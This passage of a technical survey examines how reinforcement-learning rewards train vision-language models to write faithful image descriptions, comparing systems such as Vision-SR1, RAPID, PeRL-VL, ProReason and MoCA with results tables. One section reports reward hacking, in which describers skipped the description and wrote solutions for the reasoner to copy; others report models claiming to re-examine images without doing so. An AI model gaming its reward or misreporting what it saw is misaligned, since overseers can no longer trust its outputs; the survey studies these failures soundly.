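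If the reasoner has the image, it could decline to answer when the image and the description disagree, but only if it notices the disagreement. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests a similar ability by adding misleading text to photos of places. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35.2% of the altered photos as inconsistent, and GPT-4o mini flagged 13.9%. The false text was in the photos themselves, so a faithful description would have included it.

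## Training models to write descriptions that can be relied on

Training can change what the describer writes, whereas warnings, votes and checkers act on a description that has already been written. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. When the training questions have known answers, a short program can assign the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one, so nobody has to judge the responses by hand.

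### What a reward for the answer teaches

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question about an image.
2. A program gives each response a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a small bonus for keeping to the required format.
3. The program works out each response's advantage A, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
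4. Training makes every token of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

In the most common version,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Each response is scored only against others to the same question, so it isn't penalized when the question is hard. If the responses to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

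Suppose the question about the kitchen photo is whether someone has been preparing food, and the model writes four responses.

| Description in the response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A green tomato on a chopping board | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| A green tomato on a chopping board | No | 0 | −1.73 |
| A knife beside a tomato on a chopping board | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| A knife beside a tomato on a chopping board | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |

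Training now makes the invented knife more likely. It also makes the true description less likely on balance, because the reasoning after it went wrong once. Both happen because one score covers the whole response, so every step gets the same credit, correct or not, as *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

Rewarding the answer supervises the description indirectly. If the question is what colour a tomato is and the tomato isn't red, a description that calls it red will usually lead to a wrong answer and a negative advantage. But this supervision covers only the details that decide the answer, and it is weak if the model can guess the answer without the image.

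Wang and colleagues try to prevent the damage described in the second row of the table. Their system, MoCA, alternates between thinking blocks and recognition blocks. When a response gives the wrong answer but its recognition blocks pass the "blindfolded" test, training reduces the penalty on the tokens in those blocks, on the grounds that the reasoning was at fault. This protects useful descriptions when the reasoning fails, but it would also protect a false description that passed the test.

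### Rewarding descriptions that the model can answer from

In Vision-SR1, Li and colleagues give the usual answer reward for the first pass, with the image. They add a reward for the second, in which the model has only the question q and its own description d. With R for the model in this role and a* for the known answer,

r_visual = 1 if R(q, d) = a*, otherwise 0

Training calculates advantages separately for each pass and weights the two equally. The method needs no outside judge, so it adds only a modest amount of training time. Twenty training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

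The table gives answer accuracy on HallusionBench in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer reward accounts for 14.9 of the 17.2 points gained, and the description reward for the other 2.3. Some of those 2.3 points may come from writing a description at all rather than from the reward, because the comparison model seems to have used an ordinary thinking prompt and so written no description.

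The large gains from the answer reward probably overstate how much the models' vision improved. HallusionBench's questions are yes/no, so a score of 27.1 is worse than guessing would achieve if the score counts individual questions. The untrained model may often have given answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept, and a model can gain many points by learning to use the accepted form. Li and colleagues also report a score of 33.5 on MMMU for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Gou and colleagues report 57.3.

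It is also unclear which part of the output the description reward trains. The published formulas apply the visual advantage to the tokens of the second pass, which contain reasoning and an answer. The description comes from the first pass, so if the formulas are taken literally, only the answer reward affects it. The code may work differently, and Li and colleagues clearly intend the reward to improve visual reasoning. But the literal reading would explain why adding the description reward also improved results on problems without images. On MATH-500, a set of text-only problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.2 after training on the answer reward alone and 70.8 with the description reward added, though both were below its original 73.4.

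### The language shortcut rate

Li and colleagues also measured how often the model gets the right answer without an adequate description. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the question and the description but not the image. If it can't reach the right answer, the description counts as incorrect. Then

language shortcut rate = responses with an incorrect description and a correct answer ÷ all responses

The reported average rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 10.1% without the description reward and 9.8% with it, but the seven benchmarks in the published table average 8.7% in both conditions, so the reward made essentially no difference overall. The rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% on HallusionBench, but rose from 10.8% to 13.4% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and from 5.3% to 6.5% on MMMU. The 3-billion-parameter model improved on most tests but got worse on HallusionBench, where its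 rate rose from 8.5% to 10.1%.

The rate's name overstates what it measures. When a right answer follows an inadequate description, the model may have guessed from the text, or it may have used a detail from the photo that it hadn't written down. The rate can also rise because the model gets more answers right. Since Gemini isn't given the image, the rate measures whether a description is sufficient (premise 4), not whether it is true (premise 3).

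### Letting an outside reasoner set the reward

Vision-SR1's reasoner shares the describer's language prior. RAPID, the system by Gou and colleagues, instead trains the describer to help a separate, text-only reasoner. The describer writes four descriptions for each question and is rewarded for each one that leads the reasoner, R1-Distilled-7B, to a correct answer. Training uses about 39,000 questions. After training, a different reasoner, Qwen3-8B, receives the description and the describer's tentative solution.

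The table shows answer accuracy in per cent, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the describer. The average covers seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic.

| Setting | MathVista | MathVision | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 70.3 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Outside reasoner, no training | 70.0 | 40.4 | 47.5 |
| Describer also trained on its own answers | 72.7 | 43.2 | 50.5 |
| Description reward added | 76.0 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
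| Penalty for skipping the description added | 76.1 | 43.7 | 53.2 |
| Fully trained describer, no outside reasoner | 75.0 | 29.8 | 44.7 |

Splitting the work raised the average by 5.5 points before any training. Most of that gain must come from Qwen3-8B's better reasoning, because it was largest on MathVision's competition problems and absent on MathVista. The last row supports this, since without the outside reasoner the trained describer kept almost all of its MathVista score but lost nearly 14 points on MathVision. When the trained describer also did the reasoning, with the image in view, splitting the work raised the average by only 1.4 points.

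The description reward and its penalty together added 2.7 points to the average score across the seven benchmarks and 3.4 points to the MathVista score. This fits the results of PARA, in which models had more to gain on MathVista from better descriptions than from better reasoning. The figures may be a little high, since Gou and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on these same benchmarks.

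The gain also carried over to reasoners that were not used in training. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained usable information, because phrasing suited only to R1-Distilled-7B would not have helped the others.

Training also changed which kind of description worked best. Before training, question-blind descriptions did better than question-aware ones when combined with a tentative solution. Afterwards, question-aware descriptions did better, at 53.2% against 51.1%. The rewards for question-blind descriptions fluctuated during training without a clear trend. A describer that doesn't have the question cannot tell which details will earn a reward.

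### Describers that solved the problem instead

A describer can earn this reward by skipping the description and writing out a solution, which the reasoner then copies. Gou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained without a safeguard, and the share of outputs that contained a description fell quickly. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

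To fix this, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward when an output reached the right answer without a description. The describer itself checked for descriptions, with a few worked examples in its prompt. The share of outputs with a description then stayed above 95% for the first 150 steps.

A penalty of 0.1 is enough, even though a correct solution without a description still receives 0.9, largely because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation. If all four outputs lead to the right answer and one has no description, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the last has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were the only wrong answer among the four. On a harder question, where the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the correct solution without a description has an advantage of +0.89, not far below the +1.10 for the one with a description. The penalty therefore works mainly on questions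 that the system already usually answers correctly.

Gou and colleagues audited 400 outputs by hand and found 19 without a proper description. The check caught 14 of these and missed 5. One of those 5 began by announcing a description but then derived the circumference of a circle. The check wrongly rejected only 2 of the 381 genuine descriptions.

They also tried a stricter check that marked down descriptions containing any trace of a solution. This could penalise good descriptions, because describing a clock naturally includes giving the time, which may be the answer. They report lower accuracy with the stricter check than with none (51.1% against 52.1%). That result needs confirmation, because the same scores on all seven benchmarks are also reported for two other experiments.

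A tentative solution can also make the reward unreliable. When the reasoner's input included one during training, accuracy fell to 49.5%, below the 50.5% achieved without any description reward. The reasoner could answer from the solution without using the description, so the reward no longer measured the description's quality.

### Why a stronger reasoner can be a worse teacher

R1-Distilled-7B was the best of three reasoners for setting the reward, although it wasn't the strongest.

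| Reasoner that sets the reward | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weakest | 51.9 |
| R1-Distilled-7B | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, the strongest | 51.3 |

With Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, the descriptions shrank to about 153 tokens, compared with about 654 for R1-Distilled-7B. A strong reasoner can often work out an answer from a few facts, so adding detail to the description earns the describer no extra reward. The weakest reasoner needed so much help that the describer wrote overlong texts, some of which included inaccurate solutions.

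Gou and colleagues tested whether length itself was responsible by also rewarding descriptions of about 650 tokens. They report that this barely helped and conclude that padding doesn't add information. That is plausible, but this experiment also has duplicated scores.

Another danger is that the better the reasoner is at guessing, the less the reward depends on what the describer saw. If a capable reasoner is told only that the kitchen photo shows "a chopping board in use", it can infer that someone has been preparing food. If it also infers a tomato and a knife, its answer may still be right, in which case the description still earns the reward.

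### Right answers from false descriptions

The main objection to all these rewards is that a description can lead to the right answer without being true. An example that Gou and colleagues print to show the benefits of training illustrates the problem. The image is a bar graph of miles per gallon, and the question is how many gallons of fuel an Xtam car would use in a year if it covered 4,250 miles a month on motorways.

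Before training, the 3-billion-parameter describer gave no fuel figures. Afterwards it listed them for every car, including 33 miles per gallon for the Xtam on motorways. At that rate, 51,000 miles would take about 1,545 gallons. The nearest answer option is 1,500, which corresponds to exactly 34 miles per gallon. If 1,500 is the right answer, the describer probably misread the bar by one mile per gallon, but it would still get the full reward if the reasoner picked the nearest option.

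The same description includes the Xtam's fuel consumption but ends with the false statement that "the image does not contain any information related to the question". A reasoner can ignore such a sentence and still answer correctly, so the reward does not discourage it.

Wang and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of answer-based rewards. They argue that when a question requires explicit reasoning, visual details serve as premises, so a description that supports the right conclusion has captured what matters. This holds for the details that decide the answer, but not for invented details that are irrelevant or that, like the knife, point to the right conclusion by accident. Either kind would mislead a user who reads the description to find out what is in the kitchen.

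The descriptions may still become more truthful on the whole. Four people compared descriptions that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote for 100 MathVista questions, with and without training on RAPID's description reward. They preferred the descriptions from the model trained with the reward in 62% of cases and the other descriptions in 6%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o agreed with them 87% of the time. But the paper prints only GPT-4o's instructions, which called for a single verdict on accuracy, completeness and freedom from hallucination, so a description could win by including more even if it contained just as many invented details.

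The training methods here use one question at a time. Asking more questions about each image would make the reward stricter. With fifty questions about one photo, as in *CaptionQA*, a model that invents a knife in its description would be penalized if one of the questions asks about knives.

### Rewarding truth directly

The alternative is to have a model compare the description with the image. The next table shows what three rewards would give for the question of whether someone has been preparing food, assuming the judges and the reasoner make no mistakes. The last column treats the tomato and the knife as separate statements.

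| Description | Leads to the right answer | True and sufficient | Average truth of its statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tomato on a chopping board | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A tomato on a chopping board, with a knife beside it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A flat surface | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A useful reward has to cover both the truth of the description and the correctness of the answer. Rewarding truth alone is no better than rewarding answers alone, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying almost nothing.

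Just, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *More Than the Final Answer*, use the combined test. In their system, PeRL-VL, GPT-4o sees the image and gives the description a 1 only if it is both faithful and sufficient for the question. They tried several ways of combining this with the answer reward. In the strictest, the hard gate, a right answer earns nothing unless the description also passes:

reward = r_answer × r_description

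Another version adds the two rewards together, so a right answer with a false description still earns half credit. Before this training, the full system also learns text-only reasoning from worked examples. All models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the scores measure answer accuracy.

| Training | HallusionBench | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.8 | 62.6 |
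| Answer reward only | 37.7 | 64.3 |
| Answer and description rewards, added | 47.3 | 66.6 |
| Answer and description rewards, hard gate | 47.2 | 67.2 |
| Vision-SR1 | 43.2 | 65.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 52.3 | 64.9 |
| Text-only reasoning | 41.4 | 64.1 |
| Full PeRL-VL | 55.9 | 68.8 |

Training on answers alone raised the average score but lowered the HallusionBench score by six points. This is the clearest sign that an answer reward can improve general accuracy while making a model less reliable on questions designed to expose hallucination. With the description reward, the HallusionBench score rose above its starting point. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that reward, because the model trained on answers alone didn't have to write descriptions.

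These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose answer-only training raised the same model's score by almost 15 points on the same benchmark. In the tests by Just and colleagues, Vision-SR1 did slightly worse than the untrained model. Differences in scoring and prompts probably explain much of this, since the two teams also report different scores for the untrained model (51.7 and 43.8). The low score is therefore weak evidence against Vision-SR1's method, particularly as Vision-SR1 also used different training data. But it suggests that Vision-SR1's large gain depends on the test setup.

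Two other results complicate the case for PeRL-VL. A model trained to imitate GPT-4o's descriptions and reasoning scored five points higher on HallusionBench than either version with description rewards, although its average was lower. Text-only training alone lowered the HallusionBench score, yet the full system gained almost nine points over the hard gate. Just and colleagues attribute the full system's result to control of visual hallucination, but better reasoning about correctly perceived images could produce some of the gain, and accuracy can't separate the two effects.

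A direct reward also depends on the accuracy of its judge. In tests by Deng and colleagues, false text beside an image often misled GPT-4o, and a judge that checks a description against an image could be misled in much the same way. Training could make this worse by steering the describer towards errors that the judge tends to accept. Calling an outside model is expensive too. If PeRL-VL's batches contain 512 questions, with 16 responses to each, every training step requires about 8,000 judgments.

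### Checking one statement at a time

PeRL-VL's judge gives one verdict on a whole description, so the describer isn't told which statement was false. Video-DPL, the method in *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, scores each timestamped description, or evidence unit, separately. The score is the evaluator's estimate of the probability p that the matching stretch of video supports the unit. For n units, the factuality reward is

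(p_1 + … + p_n) ÷ max(0.6 + 0.8n, n)

The denominator discourages very short lists. When the reward was a plain average, the model learned to list only the few things it was surest of. Under the revised formula, a single certain unit earns at most 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71, and two earn at most 0.91. Three or more can earn the full 1. Beyond three units, however, the formula is a plain average again, so adding a doubtful but useful observation still lowers the reward.

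A second reward checks whether a reference model can reach the trained model's answer, correct or not, from the units without the video. This comes close to testing premise 2, that the reasoner keeps to the description. In the ablation, rewarding factuality without this check made the model cautious and didn't improve its abilities.

The factuality reward is a small part of the total. It counts only when the answer is mostly right, and adds at most 0.2, while a correct multiple-choice answer adds 1. A response with a right answer and invented evidence therefore still scores higher than one with a wrong answer and true evidence.

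To train the evaluator, the researchers made pairs of captions that differ in one detail, such as an action or a number. They had a language model insert an error and then correct only that error, so that the wording would not reveal which caption was false. The evaluator gives supported descriptions an average score of 65.4 and hallucinated ones 35.8. This gap of about 30 points is larger than the 21 for its base model and the 11 for SigLip, a network that matches images with text, but hallucinated descriptions still score more than half as high as supported ones on average. People who checked a sample of the training data agreed with 97.5% of the "supported" labels but only 78% of the "not supported" ones.

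On seven video benchmarks, Video-DPL raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 45.1 and of a 3-billion-parameter model from 32.4 to 40.5. These scores mostly measure answer accuracy. The study's hallucination benchmarks test the evaluator, so they don't show how much the trained model invents.

Other methods look for signals that are easier to check:

- Perceval, the reward model in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, extracts each claim about the image from a response, compares it with the image and returns the false ones. The same paper uses this to direct the penalty at particular tokens.
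- *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) turns the visual evidence for a problem into a checklist of simple factual questions. If the model fails the checklist, training skips the update to its reasoning.
- *ViCrit* plants one small error in a human-written caption of about 200 words and rewards the model for finding the exact words. A program can mark this without a judge, although spotting someone else's error isn't the same as avoiding one's own.
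- *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* checks the captions in a model's own worked examples, partly with software that reads text in images, and trains the model only on examples that pass.

### Training perception before reasoning

Researchers can also train perception and reasoning separately without having the model write a description when it answers. In *Perception Before Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model first to perceive and then to reason. In tests by Just and colleagues, that model scored 49.6 on HallusionBench, slightly higher than the versions of PeRL-VL without text-only training.

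*From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach in more detail. On three visual mathematics datasets, 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers involved a perception error, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5. Tu and colleagues found a much lower share for an older model on MathVista, and better descriptions in PARA corrected far fewer of the errors on that dataset. The printed prompt for Claude has slots for the question, the response and the right answer, but not for the image. If Claude wasn't given the image separately, it had to infer the misreadings. In a check of 40 verdicts, 33 matched human judgment.

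To build training data for perception, Wu and colleagues had a language model write multiple-choice questions from detailed captions of 15,000 photos. They kept a question only if a VLM answered it wrongly from the image but correctly from the caption. Such questions should require careful looking but little reasoning. One asks how many streetlamps are reflected in a river at night. However, the filter can keep questions with wrong answers when the caption is wrong, because a model that reads the image correctly will appear to fail and one that trusts the caption will appear to succeed.

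The model then goes through three stages of GRPO training, on perception, text-only reasoning and visual reasoning. Wu and colleagues compared this with merged training, which mixes all the data. They also trained a version that imitated the captions in the first stage instead of answering questions about them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imitation lowered the average score on visual mathematics from 42.3% to 37.0%.

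The order of the stages mattered a lot for that model. Putting visual reasoning first and perception last gave 37.7%, while swapping only perception and text-only reasoning made little difference, at 42.9%. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the reverse order scored only about one point lower (50.0% against 51.1%), so perception-first training may matter less for stronger models. Yang and colleagues, who devised PARA, found that raising the weight of a perception reward doesn't systematically help where perception is weakest.

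All three benchmarks in the next table measure answer accuracy in per cent, but POPE is the closest to a measure of invented objects.

| Model | Training | RealWorldQA | POPE | HallusionBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 67.45 | 86.65 | 40.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Merged | 69.28 | 84.74 | 36.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Staged | 70.46 | 86.84 | 39.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 70.85 | 88.11 | 32.95 |
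| Qwen3-VL-8B | Merged | 75.56 | 87.19 | 53.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Staged | 74.51 | 87.88 | 59.54 |

Staged training improved scores by three to four points on RealWorldQA, which tests how well models answer questions about scenes, but barely changed them on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present. The changes on POPE are far smaller than the benchmark's labelling error rate.

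The HallusionBench results look more encouraging, since staged training beat merged training by 3.4 and 6.4 points. The comparison with the untrained models is less trustworthy. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scores below its older relative, which suggests that the test often failed to recognise its answers. Another untrained model, InternVL3-8B, scores 18.1% on MathVista in the same study, while Gou and colleagues report 73.6%.

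Wu and colleagues also had Claude check 3,044 of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses for perception errors. It flagged 857 before training, 805 after merged training and 781 after staged training. This count is more relevant here than any of the accuracy scores because it covers wrong objects, attributes, positions, numbers and text. It fell by about 9% with staged training, but the difference of 24 responses between the two kinds of training is too small to mean much, since Claude disagreed with people on 7 of 40 verdicts.

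## Letting the reasoner ask for another look

Training can improve the first description, but no description can cover every possible question. An alternative is to let the reasoner identify missing details and get them, either by sending a question to the describer or, if it has the image, by cropping and enlarging part of it. This approach falls between reasoning from one fixed description and answering end to end.

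For a reasoner without the image, let d_t be the description after t looks, with "+" joining two texts:

q_t = R(q, d_{t−1})

d_t = d_{t−1} + D(I, q_t)

The loop ends when the reasoner judges the description sufficient or reaches a limit on the number of looks.

Suppose the kitchen description again reads, "A bare chopping board with one green tomato on it." The reasoner has been asked what to put away before a toddler comes in, but the description covers only the top of the board, so the reasoner asks what is beside or under it. The describer looks again and reports a metal handle sticking out from underneath. The reasoner asks what the handle belongs to, and the describer answers that it is a vegetable peeler. The reasoner then tells the parent to put the peeler away.

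This worked because the reasoner asked an open question about a place the description hadn't covered. If it had asked where the knife was, the describer might have reported one in the dark edge of the board even if there was none.

### Five roles and a shared memory

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ProReason*, divide the loop among five roles, which a single model can play:

1. The Dispatcher reads the question and the notes so far, then decides which expert to consult and what to ask.
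2. The Vision Expert answers questions about the image. No other role has access to it.
3. The Insight Expert draws inferences from the notes.
4. The Referee decides whether the notes are enough to answer the question.
5. The Summarizer writes the final answer.

The notes, called the Memory, hold the Vision Expert's replies and the Insight Expert's conclusions, but not the reasoning that led to those conclusions. If the notes are still insufficient after five consultations, the system clears them and starts again. After five attempts, the Summarizer answers from the notes collected in the last one. This allows up to 25 consultations, but with GPT-4o-mini in every role the system averaged only 1.28 rounds per question on MME and 2.13 on MathVista.

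The table shows answer accuracy in per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The version of VDGD here only adds a description to the prompt, because GPT-4o-mini doesn't expose the probabilities that VDGD's decoding step needs.

| Method | MMMU | MathVista | HallusionBench | Seconds per MathVista question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 48.4 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 4.2 |
| One description (VDGD) | 51.4 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 11.5 |
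| One scene graph | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 12.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.5 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 12.0 |
| ProReason, one round | 59.2 | 52.3 | – | – |
| ProReason, up to five rounds | 61.6 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 24.8 |

ProReason beats both kinds of one-pass description. Zhou and colleagues say this is partly because earlier methods describe the image without regard to the question. That is true of the VDGD baseline, but their printed prompt for scene graphs includes a request for objects relevant to the question.

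On MMMU, the first round accounts for 10.8 of the 13.2 points gained over answering directly. Further rounds matter more on MathVista, where one round scores slightly worse than answering directly and five score slightly better.

The ablations suggest that the Referee's job, deciding when to stop, is one of the hardest. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a weaker model, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, lowered accuracy on MMMU by 10.1 points in the Referee role, 7.1 in the Vision Expert role and only 0.7 in the Dispatcher role. Separating the roles also helped when one model performed them all. Merging all five into one prompt lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 56.8%, below ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

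Zhou and colleagues also argue that the Referee filters out hallucinated information. Their evidence is that accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 57.1% with one attempt to 59.9% with five, a larger rise than on MMMU. But the Referee doesn't have the image, and it is prompted only to judge whether the notes are sufficient. It can catch a false note that leaves the question unanswerable, but it would miss a plausible invented detail, such as a knife that isn't in the image.

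### A translator that can zoom

*SeeingEye* pairs a 3-billion-parameter VLM, called the Translator, with an 8-billion-parameter text-only reasoner. The Translator can read text with separate software, crop the image, or divide it into a 4 × 4 grid and caption the most relevant squares. In one example, the question is about an animal in a poster. The Translator's first description mentions a church building but no animal. It then captions the squares containing the poster and finds a person holding a dove.

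The two models exchange a record with three fields: a free-text description, the Translator's confidence in it (low, middle or high), and the reasoner's feedback about what is missing. The Translator sends the record to the reasoner when its confidence passes a threshold or after three steps. The reasoner answers if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it can think further, run code, search, or send the record back with a request. It has to answer after three rounds.

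SeeingEye scored 60.8% on MMMU, whose questions need college-level knowledge, compared with 48.3% for its 3-billion-parameter VLM alone and 51.6% for a VLM with 32 billion parameters. On OCR-BenchV2, which tests reading text in images, it scored 34.0%, compared with 33.3% for the small VLM alone. The large gain came on MMMU, where a better reasoner helps most, and perception may have improved very little.

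An ablation reports much higher accuracy with further rounds, but its three-round score conflicts with the main results. On the "Vision" version of MMMU-Pro, a harder form of MMMU, it gives 34.21% with one round, 36.84% with two and 44.62% with three. The main results list 44.62% under the "Standard" version and only 33.33% under "Vision". The ablation's first two scores are also exactly what 13 and 14 right answers out of 38 would give, so they may come from a small sample.

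### How many rounds are worth having

*Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system, DRP, in which Qwen3-32B does the reasoning and sends questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reasoner first requests a general description, then either answers or sends up to three specific questions per round. Neither model needs extra training. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent.

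| Benchmark | VLM alone | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVision | 25.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| LogicVista | 47.9 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| MathVerse | 41.1 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 46.3 |

Again, most of the improvement comes in the first round, and by the fourth all three scores are falling. Jia and colleagues suggest that late questions add redundant information or noise. Switching off the reasoner's own thinking lowered the MathVision score at two rounds from 46.6% to 36.8%.

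The paper also tracks how often the reasoning mentions a new visual object. An end-to-end model mentions many at the start and almost none later, while DRP shows a spike each time the reasoner consults the VLM. The paper interprets these spikes as a sign of faithful reasoning. However, invented objects would produce spikes too, because the measure counts objects whether or not they are in the image.

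### What another look costs

Another look can supply details the first description missed, but it can also add invented ones. DRP's reasoner can ask six specific questions over two rounds. If each is about a different sharp object that isn't in the kitchen, and the describer wrongly answers yes 3% of the time, the chance of at least one invented object is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. Questions with a false premise are even riskier, and the reasoner may write one based on its own expectations even when the user's question was neutral.

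Another look may not correct a misreading, either. In one of ProReason's failures, the Vision Expert reads a clock showing 4:30 as 6:25. None of the answer options matches, and the Referee calls the question unsolvable. The Dispatcher could have had the clock checked at this point, but it asks the Insight Expert which option is closest to 6:25, and the system answers 6:30. Zhou and colleagues found that such misreadings were common among ProReason's errors. They also looked for cases in which one role contradicted another and found none, because the later roles accepted what was already in the notes.

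Jia and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which repeated questions corrected a count of kangaroos from 15 to 14. But a text-only reasoner can't directly tell which of two counts is right. It can ask for the position of each kangaroo and count the positions, which at least makes the describer do something different the second time. Asking the same model the same question again is more likely to produce the same mistake. If the original image was too coarse, a crop is a better check because it gives the encoder new detail.

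The extra calls also make each question slower and more expensive to answer. On MathVista, ProReason used an average of 2,239 input tokens and 789 output tokens per question. A direct answer used 368 and 52, and a single description followed by an answer used 956 and 263. SeeingEye cost about 1.2 cents per MMMU question, about as much as running the 32-billion-parameter VLM three times and taking the best result, which gave almost the same accuracy (60.7%).

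A system could use those calls to check claims as well as fill gaps. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) score each reasoning step for faithfulness and use the scores to choose the next action. They report up to 24% better perceptual faithfulness than prompting or other tool-using methods, with no loss of accuracy. Perceptual faithfulness comes closer to measuring invented details than anything reported for ProReason, SeeingEye or DRP.

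### The case for mixing seeing and thinking

Wang and colleagues built MoCA, which also separates perception from reasoning but alternates between blocks of each in a single response. They reject looking once and then thinking in isolation, because people keep returning to what they see as their ideas change. They also consider systems that call external tools over several turns slow and complicated to train, so MoCA does everything in one model. Its training protects useful recognition blocks when the reasoning fails, and penalizes recognition blocks more heavily when both the answer and the blindfolded test fail.

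Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the interleaved format, without training, lowered its accuracy on MMMU from 54.3% to 49.9%, and on V*, a test about small objects in detailed photos, from 71.4% to 68.3%. After full training, its accuracy on V* rose to 86.6%. When trained without the perception reward, the model reached only 79.7% on V* but did slightly better on MathVista (74.4% against 73.8%).

The main comparison doesn't include a pipeline with a separate describer and reasoner, so it doesn't test whether interleaving is better. ProReason's results with the same VLM allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many points accuracy changed from each study's own baseline.

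| System built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | MathVista |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProReason, same model in every role | +5.2 | −0.1 |
| ProReason, larger text-only models in the other roles | +14.4 | +3.9 |
| MoCA | +0.5 | +5.6 |

ProReason does better on MMMU, where the larger models' knowledge helps, and MoCA does better on MathVista. MoCA needs training but no second model when it answers, while ProReason needs a second model but no training. These comparisons don't show which method invents fewer visual details.

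We also don't know how much MoCA re-examines the image in its later recognition blocks. In its example about a management agreement, the model writes that it has reviewed the rest of the document and found no other cost limit, but no new image enters its input at that point. In the image-swap experiments, models that wrote that they were looking again mostly failed to detect that the picture had changed. MoCA's training may have made it better at detecting such changes, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

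### Cropping and zooming

Models that "think with images" do receive new visual input. They choose a region, and software crops it, enlarges it and adds the result to their input. OpenAI's o3 made the approach popular in 2025. A close view could show whether the dark edge of the board is a blade, but it also removes the surroundings that help identify an object. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) discusses this trade-off.

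*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with and without zooming. The effect on accuracy ranged from none for DeepEyes to a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, another test of fine detail. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points on that test but lost 3.7 points on a set of real-world questions. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found no stable increase in the range of problems that two open agents could solve.

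To find out whether the crops themselves mattered, Wang and colleagues measured the model's probability for the right option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one:

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option)

They compared g after the real crop with g after a random crop of the same shape. For DeepEyes, the real crop raised g by 0.412 on average and the random crop by 0.359, so most of the increase came from zooming itself, regardless of what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average increases were 0.200 and 0.001. Its crops did carry information, but 64% of its zooms came when g was already above 0.95 and there was little left to learn.

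When every crop was random, DeepEyes stayed at about 83% on V*, while Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Mini-o3 often identified the crop as the wrong region and requested another, and it ran out of calls on 84.8% of the questions. Forcing an answer at that point recovered only part of the loss. Mini-o3 was at least using the evidence in the crops, but it had no sensible way to stop requesting them.

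The most direct evidence on false claims comes from *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced a model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or didn't, then checked what the model wrote next. FaithTwI is their own model. All figures are percentages on V*.

| Model | Claims to see an object missing from the crop | Denies an object visible in the crop | Answer accuracy |
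| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 1.6 | 85.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9 | 2.3 | 84.3 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| FaithTwI without worked examples | 96.3 | 0.0 | 88.0 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 8.7 | 90.1 |

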